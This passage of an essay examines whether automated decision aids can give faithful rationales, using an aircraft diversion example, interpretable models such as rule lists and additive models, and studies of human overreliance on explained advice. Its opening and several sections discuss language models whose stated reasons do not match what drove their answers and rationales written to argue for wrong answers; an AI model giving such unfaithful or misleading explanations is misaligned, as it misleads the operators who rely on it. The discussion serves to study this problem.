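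Naming a strong, artificial concept is also much easier than giving a rationale. To explain why it chose Cheyenne, a model would have to report which of many ordinary considerations affected the result and how they combined, and these experiments don't test whether it can do that.

### Is this a double standard?

People also misreport their reasons. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have little direct access to the causes of their own judgments. In one experiment, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the right. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked. One of Young's six hints also used position, always moving the wrong answer to the first position, but it influenced the models less than the other hints did.

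The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people may hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. This is a serious objection to a strict reading of the 2017 warning, because NASA's pattern is modeled on airline crews, and captains work well with first officers whose explanations may be partly invented.

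One reply is that captains already know a lot about their first officers. They have similar training, and they know how a tired or nervous colleague is likely to go wrong. Riedl argues that we can't predict AI systems the way we predict other people, because those systems don't solve problems the way we do. This makes a model's inaccurate explanations harder to notice and correct.

Airlines test pilots in simulators rather than relying on their explanations alone, and accident investigators use flight recorders as well as interviews. If thousands of dispatchers use the same model, a hidden flaw can affect all of them, while different people are more likely to make different mistakes.

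It is also reasonable to ask for better evidence from a model than from a captain, because it is much easier to get. Developers can give a model the same case hundreds of times, with and without a dispatcher's remark, but nobody can make a captain forget the remark and decide again.

But Zerilli and colleagues' argument counts against demanding a complete account of a model's calculation, since no first officer could give one of their own thinking either. A fairer standard for both is the basic test of faithfulness, which checks whether the advice changes when the stated reason no longer applies. A dispatcher can test a language model this way by changing the relevant fact and asking again, preferably in a new conversation so that its earlier answer doesn't influence the result.

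## Can the model be built so that its rationale is how it decides?

An explanation can be unfaithful only if it is separate from the calculation behind the advice. An inherently interpretable model's calculation is simple enough for a person to read as the rationale. NASA's diversion planner comes close to this, but people wrote its formula by hand. Other methods learn readable models from data, much as training sets the weights of a neural network.

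### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018) makes the best-known argument for such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that people should not use a black box for high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model would do as well. A black box is a model that is too complicated to understand or whose owner keeps it secret.

The argument depends heavily on the claim that readable models are often as accurate as unreadable ones. Rudin makes this claim mainly for data in tables of meaningful factors, such as age or runway length. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team made significant improvements by reading its models. This exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. Rudin also suggests a reason to expect accurate readable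 models to exist. If many different models fit the data about equally well (the Rashomon effect), at least one of them is probably readable.

Rudin's next premise is that an explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful, because one that matched the model everywhere could replace it. Rudin adds that users can't trust an explanation that is wrong 10% of the time. The premise seems too strong for explanations of a single case. "Denver would have won with a medical score of 0.9" can be exactly true of a network without reproducing the rest of it.

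But even a correct explanation may leave out too much. Rudin shows two almost identical heat maps for a photo of a dog, one explaining the label "Siberian husky" and the other the label "transverse flute".

Black boxes also cause problems for the people who use them. US courts use COMPAS, a secret formula, to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It does not consider how serious the current crime is, so judges have to allow for that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this. A dispatcher who knows something the system doesn't is in a similar position. COMPAS also needs more than 130 factors. If people mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 - 0.99^130).

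Rudin considers a rule that would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require companies to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. Both would allow black boxes where no interpretable model performs as well, although Rudin had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a black box.

### Rule lists and decision trees

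A rule list is a series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies gives the answer. An algorithm called CORELS produced Rudin's main example, which predicts an arrest within two years if:

- the person is male and 18 to 20 years old
- otherwise, the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses
- otherwise, the person has more than three prior offenses

If none of these applies, it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County in Florida, this list and COMPAS had similar error rates.

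CORELS searches for the list with the lowest value of:

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, a list of three rules that gets 8% of cases wrong scores 0.11. A list of eight rules that gets 5% wrong scores 0.13, so CORELS picks the shorter one. On the Florida data, CORELS found the best possible list in less than a minute.

Suppose an airline's list of rules rejects an airport if the runway is too short, otherwise rejects it if the trauma center is more than 20 miles away, and otherwise accepts it. If the runway is long enough and the trauma center is 25 miles away, the second rule is the whole reason for the rejection. An operator whose passenger doesn't need a trauma center can dispute that reason. But the reason for accepting an airport is that none of the earlier rules applied, which is hard to take in when there are 50 of them.

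A decision tree's rationale is the path of answers that led to the result. A tree with four yes/no questions on each path can have 16 endings, but the operator only has to read four answers. Common methods build trees one question at a time, and Rudin warns that they might use 200 conditions where 5 would be just as accurate. Newer methods search for the best small tree, but *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) found that methods designed to produce compact models took significantly longer to train.

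Rules and trees of this kind are less suited to answering "why Cheyenne and not Denver?" because both airports might satisfy the airline's list, with nothing to show which is better.

### Additive models

A generalized additive model gives each factor its own curve and adds up the results:

g(expected outcome) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + ... + fₙ(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the factors, f₁ to fₙ are curves learned from data, and b is a constant. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) explains that the function g depends on the task. It can leave a rating unchanged, while for a probability p it is usually the log odds, log(p / (1 - p)).

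The weighted sum for Cheyenne and Denver is an additive model in which every curve is a straight line. With other curves, the model could learn that a trauma center 3 miles away is much better than one 15 miles away, but 40 and 50 miles are equally bad. The difference between two airports' scores is still a sum with one term per factor, so contrastive questions have exact answers.

This form cannot represent min(T, M), the lower of the time and medical care scores, because a single curve for medical care would have to treat Cheyenne and Denver alike. Designers can add a term for a pair of factors, f(T, M), which an operator can view as a heat map. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a widely used model of this kind, builds its curves and heat maps from many small decision trees.

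### Pneumonia and asthma

An additive model with pair terms produced one of the best-known examples of a rationale exposing a dangerous pattern. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues used it to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. The model had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. According to *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018), Caruana and colleagues concluded that the likely reason was the prompt and aggressive care asthma patients typically got.

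The pattern was real, so the predictions could be accurate as long as hospitals kept treating asthma patients this way. But *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) points out that a hospital using the model to decide whom to admit would have given these patients lower priority, and so withheld the care that made them look safe.

A neural network could have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS conference abstract, reports that the additive model was as accurate as the best neural networks the researchers had trained on the same data years earlier.

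The additive form also made the pattern easy to correct. In an invented example, a patient's risk without the asthma term is 10%, or -2.2 in log odds. An asthma term of -0.5 would lower the risk to about 6.3%, and setting the term to 0 would return it to 10%. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes an edit of this kind, and another that smooths a sudden rise in risk between ages 81 and 87. It calls the asthma edit conservative because one could argue that asthma should raise the predicted risk. Developers could instead add the missing treatment information and retrain the model.

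A person still had to look at the asthma term and know enough medicine to see that it was dangerous. The researchers also had time to study the model before any hospital relied on it. So this case is strong evidence that readable models help developers, but weaker evidence that an operator would catch such a problem during an emergency.

### How much accuracy do readable models give up?

For tables of named factors, recent benchmarks support Rudin's claim only in part. TabArena is a public benchmark that ranks methods with Elo ratings, as in chess. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, selected its 51 datasets by hand, and a 400-point lead means that a method should win 91% of comparisons. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reproduce a recent version of the leaderboard, which includes a rival model of their own:

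| Method | All datasets | Predicting a category | Predicting a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 988 | 1,070 | 435 |
| EBM | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 |
| LightGBM (many combined decision trees) | 1,411 | 1,416 | 1,515 |
| Kumo-Tabular (network trained in advance on other tables) | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 |

These ratings imply that the EBM would lose to LightGBM on about 71% of datasets and to Kumo-Tabular on about 98%. But Elo ratings don't reflect the size of each win. The leaderboard also estimates that using the best method for each dataset would reduce error by an average of 21% compared with the EBM, 17% compared with LightGBM and 4% compared with Kumo-Tabular. So switching from an EBM to LightGBM typically reduces error only slightly, while switching to the newest networks reduces it considerably more.

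On some problems, the difference can almost disappear. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports a score of 0.8430 for an EBM, 0.8432 for a neural network and 0.8440 for a pretrained network. The EBM scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while the pretrained network took 19 minutes.

Shorter models may lose more accuracy. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares six methods on 40 datasets, 16 of them artificial, by how well they rank positive cases above negative ones (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). The EBM averaged 0.919, LightGBM 0.917, and the two compact models the paper proposes 0.911 and 0.905. In *Learning to model pediatric asthma exacerbation from multiple risk factors* (2026), short readable models did worse than a neural network, but they showed how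 pairs of risk factors, such as temperature and air pollution, acted together.

Billa and colleagues cite *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of additive models, as strong evidence against a general trade-off. I would make a narrower claim, that the best additive models nearly match combined decision trees but the newest networks have moved ahead since Rudin wrote. These benchmarks also use fixed datasets, so they can't measure improvements like those in New York, where people read a model and then corrected the data.

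### When readable models are hard to understand

A model can have a readable form and still be too large to read. An additive model with 30 factors has 30 curves and can have up to 435 heat maps, one for each pair of factors. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle only about seven items at once. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) calls additive models highly interpretable only if they are "adequately simple", and says they are harder to interpret when there are more than two possible answers.

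Factors that carry the same information, such as distance and flying time, can make individual curves misleading. For a remote airport, one additive model might subtract 0.3 for distance and 0.3 for flying time, while another subtracts 0.6 for flying time and nothing for distance. The two models give identical ratings, but an operator who saw only the second might conclude that distance doesn't matter. Statisticians call this problem concurvity, and *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) cites a training method designed to reduce it.

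People may also ignore an interpretable model's rationale, even when it is faithful and they could understand it. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) cites several studies in which explanations and interpretable models had little effect on people's decisions, though other studies found benefits.

### Naming the concepts in an image

Rule lists and additive models need meaningful inputs, so they are unsuited to the raw pixels of a radar image. A concept bottleneck model instead uses a network to estimate concepts that people have named, then a simpler model to calculate the answer from those concepts alone. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the term in 2020 and found such models about as accurate as ordinary networks on knee X-rays and photographs of birds.

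For an airport, the second step might be:

rating = 0.9 - 0.5 × storm - 0.2 × wet runway

If the network puts the chance of a storm on the approach at 0.8 and of a wet runway at 0.5, the rating is 0.4. If a pilot who has just landed then reports that the storm has passed, the operator can change the storm value to 0, which raises the rating to 0.8.

This works properly only if each value means what its label says. Developers often train both steps together and reward accurate ratings as well as accurate concepts. Suppose ambulance delays affect the ratings in the training data but aren't one of the concepts. The network could then learn to output a storm value of 0.9 when there is a long ambulance delay and 0.7 when there isn't. Both values correctly indicate a storm, but they produce penalties of 0.45 and 0.35, so information about ambulances has leaked through the storm concept.

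An operator who saw 0.9 would think the network was more certain of the storm. An operator who could see the storm and changed either value to 1 would erase the information about ambulances without knowing it. Developers can limit leakage by training the concepts separately and passing on only "yes" or "no". The model then loses the information about ambulances, and perhaps some accuracy, unless someone adds that information as a concept and labels the training data for it.

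Rudin describes another design, in which a network compares parts of a new image with parts of its training images. It might identify a sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training images. The weighted similarities determine the answer. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. But the network also learned what counts as similar, so its comparisons don't explain why two heads match.

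### Copying a policy into a tree

In control tasks, a network learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. VIPER, a method that Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama proposed in 2018, copies such a policy into a decision tree:

1. Run the network and record its action in each situation.
2. Train a tree to choose the same actions.
3. Let the tree act, and record the situations it gets into.
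4. Add the network's choices in those situations to the data, and train a new tree.

The last two steps repeat. They are needed because one wrong decision could put the tree in a situation that the network would have avoided and that the tree has no examples of.

VIPER also gives more weight to situations in which a bad choice does more harm. The weight is the expected score of the best action minus that of the worst. In clear air, these scores might be 0.90 and 0.85, for a weight of 0.05. Next to a storm, they might be 0.90 and 0.10, for a weight of 0.80, so that situation counts 16 times as much when the tree is trained.

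TREPAN, the 1990s program, also copies a network into a tree, but the network kept making the decisions. With VIPER, the tree can make the decisions itself, so its path is the real basis for each action even if the network would have chosen differently. It is also easier to prove things about a tree than about a network. Bastani and colleagues proved that their tree would never lose at a toy version of the video game Pong.

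The tree still has to be small, and its inputs have to be meaningful. It also gives the conditions that led to the advice but not the consequences of ignoring it. If a pilot asks why the system recommends descending now, the tree might show only that the aircraft is above 9,000 feet and within 30 miles of the airport. The pilot may need to know that waiting would leave the aircraft too high to land.

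### Combining a network with a planner

For some tasks, nobody knows of an interpretable model as accurate as a neural network. Language is the clearest case, since no published rule list or additive model can answer questions as well as a large language model. But the network doesn't have to make the whole decision. A language model could detect from a hospital's notices that its trauma center has closed, and an explicit planner could then choose the airport.

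The same division works for weather. The earlier weighted sum gave time a weight of 0.3, medical care 0.5 and safety 0.2. A network could estimate the chance of a thunderstorm from radar images, and the planner could set each airport's safety score to 1 minus that chance. Denver's chance is 10%, so its safety score is 0.9. If new images raise Cheyenne's chance from 20% to 60%, its total falls from 0.79 to 0.71, and the planner now recommends Denver, which scores 0.72.

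| Operator's question | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Why Denver and not Cheyenne? | Denver gains 0.10 from safety and 0.06 from time, and loses 0.15 from medical care | Planner |
| What if medical care matters more? | Shifting 0.05 of weight from time to medical care puts Cheyenne ahead, by 0.725 to 0.71 | Planner |
| What if a storm at Cheyenne is less likely? | Cheyenne is ahead if the chance is below 55% | Planner |
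| Why do you expect that weather? | No ready-made rationale | Network |

The planner shows that the recommendation depends on whether the chance of a storm is above or below 55%. The operator can check the planner's estimate of that chance against another forecast or a pilot's report, and replace it if necessary.

Developers can also check the network's estimates against whether a storm occurred, which they couldn't do with an overall rating. If storms followed about 60% of the network's 60% forecasts, the operator has some reason to rely on the next one. But this record wouldn't show whether today's radar images are unlike anything in the training data.

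The design helps only if the network estimates facts and leaves the judgments to the planner. If the network output a score for "overall suitability", most of the rationale would again be hidden in the network. The storm estimate could also come to reflect things other than the chance of a storm if developers trained the network to make the planner's final choices match those of past dispatchers. Training it only on whether storms occurred would not reward this.

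## Do rationales improve operators' decisions?

A rationale can be faithful and easy to read without improving an operator's decisions. The operator may not look at it, or may find it convincing even though the advice is wrong. Only experiments can show whether rationales help, and the NASA group ran some with its planner's intended users.

### What pilots and dispatchers thought of NASA's planner

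In the ground-station study by Brandt and colleagues, four dispatchers and two airline pilots each followed up to 30 simulated flights in two 50-minute scenarios. Each scenario called for about six diversions. In one scenario, participants had the teaming features: the table of factors and weights, the sliders, and an electronic checklist. In the other, they had the planner's ranked list of airports and a paper checklist. After each scenario, they rated several statements from 1 to 9.

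| What participants rated | With features | Without | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the diversions they chose were appropriate | 7.83 | 6.33 | .01 |
| Confidence that the planner's recommendations were appropriate | 6.67 | 5.33 | .17 |
| Agreement that the recommendations were acceptable | 6.67 | 5.33 | .12 |
| Willingness to rely on the planner without hesitation | 5.67 | 5.17 | .41 |
| Willingness to rely on it in a very hard, urgent case | 8.00 | 7.33 | .24 |

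The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the features had no effect. Only participants' confidence in their own choices rose significantly at the usual threshold of .05. When asked to compare the two versions directly, all six preferred the one with the features. One said that no dispatcher would be "comfortable with making a decision without knowing why".

These ratings don't show that the decisions got better. An operator who becomes more confident in a poor choice is worse off, because they are less likely to reconsider it. To measure decision quality, researchers would need independent experts to judge each diversion, or scenarios in which the planner's top recommendation was known to be wrong. Battiste and colleagues also report that workload was lower with the features, according to both ratings and data on where participants looked. That is a benefit if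 the display saved participants a search for information, but people can also lower their workload by checking less.

The study also didn't compare having a rationale with having none. In both scenarios, a window showed the recommended airport's weather and runway, a rating of the route, and short statements of the planner's reasoning. The teaming features added the table, the sliders and the electronic checklist all at once, so the higher confidence could have come from any of them.

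For the flight-deck study, Battiste and colleagues moved the features to an electronic flight bag, a portable computer that pilots use in the cockpit. Twelve airline pilots each flew three 15-minute scenarios with the features and three without. The pilots significantly preferred having the features, but their ratings of situation awareness, workload and trust didn't differ. These ratings don't support the claims in the paper's abstract that pilots reported a lower workload and that the features lead to more trust when it is appropriate and less when it is not.

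These results don't rule out a benefit either. With 12 pilots who each try both versions, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 0.9 standard deviations or larger. The study could easily have missed a smaller but still useful improvement.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

Researchers outside aviation have measured decisions more directly, mostly with crowd workers, who do short online tasks for pay. These researchers usually look for appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance means accepting wrong advice.

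Improved accuracy can hide overreliance. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a study of fake hotel reviews in which people were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% of the time with an AI that gave explanations. But the AI was right 87.0% of the time on its own. People would have done best by accepting all of its advice, so the explanations may simply have persuaded them to accept more of it.

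Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Crowd workers judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from the entrance test for US law schools. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law school questions. Some participants saw its answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words or phrases for reviews and a short argument for law school questions. Each condition had about 100 people.

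On the beer reviews, people averaged 82% accuracy on their own, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights supporting the AI's answer. Adding such explanations made no significant difference on any of the three tasks. But for beer reviews and law school questions, the explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

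The law school questions are especially relevant to language models because wrong advice came with a well-written argument for it, as it might if a dispatcher asked one to defend a poor choice of airport. One of the researchers wrote the arguments, condensing a textbook's explanation for each correct answer and inventing a supporting argument in the same style for each wrong one.

In another version, participants also saw the case for the AI's second choice whenever its confidence was low. They agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as the researchers intended, but their final answers were not significantly more accurate. After rejecting the AI's answer, they still had to find the right one. An operator who rejects Cheyenne likewise has to pick another airport, and may pick a worse one.

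People still liked this version. On the law school questions, 63% of those who saw it found the AI's help useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only the answer and confidence. The NASA participants preferred the teaming features, but those features may likewise not have improved their decisions.

### Making people think first

One response is to make people think before they accept advice. In medicine, such interventions are called cognitive forcing functions and include checklists and a deliberate pause before a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with 199 crowd workers. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's advice, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to click a button to see it.

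The task was to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a photo of a meal and replace it with something similar in flavor. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. It also showed how much each suggested replacement would reduce carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice and explanation | Advice, explanation and forcing |
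|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Explained advice improved decisions overall but made them much worse when the advice was wrong. Cognitive forcing reduced this harm but didn't eliminate it. No group received advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much of the harm came from the explanation rather than the advice itself.

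Forcing also seems to have made people do worse when the AI was right. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, and the figures imply that on the rest, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time without forcing and 67% with it. If people behaved the same way with a more reliable AI, forcing would lower overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 80% of the time. An airline might accept this if following bad advice does far more harm than hesitating over good advice.

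People who trusted or liked a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, forcing raised accuracy on questions where the advice was wrong from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy mental effort, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Among the rest, the rise from 3% to 6% was not statistically significant.

### The cost of checking

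*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that overreliance is not inevitable, because people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit of checking. If an AI is wrong 20% of the time and each mistake costs someone $2, a check that catches every error saves an average of 40 cents per decision. Checking is then worthwhile for anyone who would accept less than 40 cents for the effort.

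The researchers tested this idea with mazes in five studies with a total of 731 participants. A simulated AI said which of four exits was the real one and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path through the maze, and when the AI was wrong the path went through a wall. Invented costs show what the theory predicts:

| How the person could check | Effort | Worth it if a mistake costs $2? | Worth it if a mistake costs $4? |
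|---|---|---|---|
| Solve an easy maze | 10 cents | Yes | Yes |
| Follow the highlighted path in a hard maze | 20 cents | Yes | Yes |
| Follow written directions ("left, up, right...") in a hard maze | 50 cents | No | Yes |
| Solve a hard maze | 90 cents | No | No |

The results mostly fit this pattern. In the first study, with 340 people, highlighted paths reduced overreliance in hard mazes but made no difference in easy ones, where people could readily check the answer themselves. Vasconcelos and colleagues also expected a reduction in medium-sized mazes but didn't find one. In later studies, explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to check, and people relied less on wrong advice when correct answers paid more.

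The theory gives mixed predictions for aviation. A bad diversion can kill people, so checking is worthwhile even if it takes a lot of effort. But an emergency leaves little time or attention for checking, and good automation rarely fails. If the AI in the example were wrong once in 1,000 cases instead of once in five, checking would save only 0.2 cents on average when a mistake costs $2. People may therefore stop reading a reliable system's rationales and miss the rare error that a rationale would have revealed.

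### Explanations that let people verify the answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, propose as a general rule that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the answer. The maze path does this well because anyone can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall, even though finding the way out is hard.

Most explanations show why an AI made a decision, but not whether the decision was right. For example, an AI might call a film review positive and highlight its enthusiastic opening. If the last paragraph says the film was terrible, the highlights would accurately explain the AI's decision without showing that it was wrong.

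To support their rule, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. They ask whether people and the AI together did better than either alone.

| Could people use the explanation to verify the answer? | Results | Together they did better than either alone |
|---|---|---|
| No | 24 | 3 |
| Yes | 5 | 5 |

In the three exceptions, people also beat the AI when they saw only its answer and confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld chose the studies and classified the explanations after the results were known. There are also only five results, one of which is the maze research.

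The meal experiment, which is not among the 29, suggests that the rule is incomplete, because people may not check the AI's advice even when an explanation lets them. Buçinca and colleagues showed participants a list of the ingredients the AI had recognized. When the AI was wrong, the ingredient highest in carbohydrates was in the photo but missing from the list. Participants could have caught the error by comparing the two, but without forcing, they picked the right ingredient in only 8% of these cases.

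The book reviews in the study by Bansal and colleagues are a different kind of exception, because highlights improved accuracy by 5% over confidence alone when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest that the AI's mistakes were obvious, since most people working alone judged those reviews correctly. People's ability to verify advice therefore depends partly on what they already know, which should favor dispatchers over crowd workers.

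A choice of airport is harder to verify than a path through a maze. Fok and Weld consider a maze with three exits in which the AI has to name the nearest. Drawing the path to that exit doesn't show that the other two are farther away. They predict that drawing the shortest paths to all three would help. Similarly, a long list of Cheyenne's merits wouldn't show that it is better than Denver. NASA's table covers several airports, so it gives the operator more information for comparing them.

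Even so, an operator can verify only parts of that table. They can find the runway length on the airport chart and call a trauma center to confirm that it's open. In an earlier NASA study, one participant praised the planner because "you don't just blindly trust, you can verify by literally looking at the ATIS" (an airport's recorded broadcast of its weather and runway conditions). But nobody can verify what the weather will be in 40 minutes or look up how much medical care should count against flying time.

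This uncertainty also affects how researchers should score operators. Suppose a forecast gives Cheyenne a 5% chance of storms, a dispatcher follows the planner's advice to send a flight there, and a storm closes the runway. By the usual definition of appropriate reliance, the dispatcher relied too much on the planner, although the choice was sensible. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the operator followed the advice when the AI could be expected to do better than the operator alone. That is fairer to operators, but researchers would need good estimates of how well the operator and the AI each perform in each kind of case.

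### Graphs or text for a language model's reasons?

In *GRAPHIONALE*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested rationales written by the language model GPT-5.4 on 204 crowd workers, who solved 15 problems each. Some did logic puzzles in words, such as working out when a person could have gone to the park, and others completed visual patterns. Participants answered each problem, then read a rationale and could change their answer. Five of the 15 rationales argued for a wrong answer.

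Half of the conditions showed the rationale as ordinary text. The others showed the same argument as a graph, with lines from premises to conclusions and different colors for support and objections. The table gives the effect of using a graph instead of text.

| | Logic puzzles | Visual patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a wrong rationale and choosing the right answer | 12.7 percentage points more often | 23.3 points less often |
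| Rating of satisfaction | 0.76 points lower | 0.74 points higher |

In both cases, people were more satisfied with the format that helped them less. If Wang and colleagues had asked only for opinions, as in much of the published NASA research, they would have recommended the wrong format for both kinds of problem.

The verifiability account explains much of this. In a logic puzzle, each line of the graph represents a step the reader can check against the facts in the puzzle. The benefit appeared only on hard questions, as in the mazes. For visual patterns, the graph described shapes in words, which the reader had to translate back into shapes. Participants asked the designers to mark the relevant features on the image itself. For an operator who uses radar images, an outline around the storm might therefore be more useful than a diagram of the argument for avoiding it.

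Graphs reduced overreliance more among people who enjoy mental effort than among other participants, but also made these people more likely to reject correct rationales. Every participant saw some kind of rationale, so the experiment can't show whether either format was better than no rationale.

### Showing the situation before the advice

Operators may also make better decisions if they understand the situation before seeing any advice. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, tested this in two experiments, each with 90 online participants who had to decide whether to land a probe on Mars. Some participants first saw where the navigation satellites and dust storms were and the probe's angle of entry into the atmosphere. The others saw the proposed path first.

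All of them then studied six charts of the path, covering factors such as speed and heat, and made a decision before seeing the computer's recommendation. In the second experiment, the computer was right only 60% of the time and failed under a condition that participants weren't told about. Srivastava and colleagues report that people who had seen the background information made better judgments both before and after the advice, and were better at working out when the computer failed.

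*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) then compared this background information with one-sentence explanations. Each explanation cited two or three of the charts as the reason for the recommendation. When the recommendation was wrong, the cited charts were ambiguous or contradicted it, so an attentive participant could have noticed the error. Both groups agreed with the computer about equally often in their final decisions, but the group that saw the background information relied less on wrong advice and was better at identifying the conditions in which the computer failed.

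This is some of the most relevant evidence for operators, because the task resembles theirs and the better method didn't require explaining the computer's reasoning. It has weaknesses, though. Two of the four groups came from the earlier experiments, so assignment to the groups was not fully random. The participants needed no relevant experience, and in the earlier experiments they had no time limit.

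### Does questioning advice require a rationale?

In these experiments, people's decisions often improved without a rationale, although the 2017 warning assumes that operators need one to question advice usefully. Seeing only the AI's answer and confidence raised people's accuracy on beer reviews from 82% to 89%, and information about Mars helped people recognize the computer's errors. Rationales often failed to make people question bad advice.

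A rationale can still save an operator time by showing which fact to check. In the earlier weighted sum, Cheyenne led Denver by 0.07. Denver would win under any of these conditions:

| Factor | Cheyenne's score | Denver wins if that score falls below |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 0.9 | 0.76 |
| Time | 0.6 | 0.37 |
| Safety | 0.8 | 0.45 |

A dispatcher with time for one phone call should probably call the trauma center, because Cheyenne's lead depends on medical care and a fairly small error about that care would reverse the recommendation. If the display falsely listed safety as the main reason, the dispatcher might call the airport instead, hear that the runway was fine, and send the flight to a city whose trauma center had closed.

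Faithfulness matters more to an operator than Fok and Weld suggest. They argue that it matters less than verifiability for a single decision, since a correct path out of a maze is useful no matter how the AI found it. That is true when the explanation proves the answer, but a reason for a diversion proves very little and mainly directs the operator's attention. Fok and Weld also accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what a system can do, which matters to a dispatcher who uses the same planner every day.

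But the thresholds in the table are counterfactuals, so they don't require a rationale in the full sense. A program could also compute them for a neural network whose inputs have familiar names.

None of these studies tested whether rationales improve the decisions of the operators who would use them. A direct test would give dispatchers the same recommendations with a faithful rationale, with only the thresholds, or with neither. Some recommendations would have to be wrong, and independent experts would have to judge the diversions the dispatchers chose.

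## How can operators question automation that gives no rationale?

In the Cheyenne case, the operator wanted to know why the system recommended Cheyenne, why it didn't recommend Denver, what it would recommend if time mattered more, and how sure it was. An operator cannot get an answer to the first question from a neural network that outputs only ratings, but can get partial answers to the other three. For emergencies that leave no time to ask, people have to settle these questions in advance.

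### Changing an input and asking again

An operator can enter a different fact, run the network again and compare the ratings. This directly answers "what if?" and partly answers "why not Denver?", because the operator may find a change that would put Denver ahead. Some programs search automatically for such changes, called counterfactuals, but an operator who chooses the change can test the exact fact in doubt.

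The result shows only what the network would do in the cases the operator tried, not why. As with the gradient, a dispatcher who tested only small changes to Cheyenne's medical score in the min(T, M) network would see no effect, and might wrongly conclude that medical care doesn't matter.

Operators can test priorities less easily than facts. Battiste and colleagues provided sliders for "what if exploration", but an ordinary network has no equivalent, so an operator can't ask what would happen if time mattered more unless the designers made priorities one of the inputs.

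Operators can also use this kind of testing to get the answer they want. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) gave 32 professional pilots three emergencies in an Airbus A320 simulator. Some of the pilots had an assistant that recommended airports and let them edit its criteria, such as the minimum fuel left on arrival. When their favorite airport was missing from the recommendations, a few pilots relaxed criteria they considered unimportant. If the airport then appeared, they took this as confirmation. One pilot could not make it appear and reconsidered. A display that listed every criterion the pilot had relaxed would make it harder to mistake the edited recommendation for an independent second opinion.

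The pilots most often asked what the assistant took into account. Seventeen of the 32 asked questions such as whether the fuel figure included final reserves, while only three asked why it had recommended a particular airport. A supplier can answer the first kind of question for a neural network by listing its inputs, although the list won't show how the network uses them.

### Checking the advice against other data

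An operator can check whether Cheyenne's runway is open without knowing how the system chose Cheyenne. This kind of check works equally well for advice from a neural network, a genetic algorithm or a colleague. It can reveal that a recommendation is based on false information, though it doesn't directly answer any of the four questions.

The second source has to be independent. If two weather services are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in only 1% of cases. If both use the same faulty sensor, they can be wrong together in 10% of cases, so their agreement adds little evidence that they are right.

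The operator also has to know what to check. In one of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, Hamburg's airport closed and the assistant recommended nearby Hanover. The assistant's data on Hanover was accurate, but its recommendation did not account for the many other flights that would also divert there. Six of the eight pilots who had only recommendations chose Hanover without thinking about the traffic, compared with one of eight who had the same data without AI support. Checking the displayed weather and runway would not have revealed the problem.

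### Confidence and unfamiliar inputs

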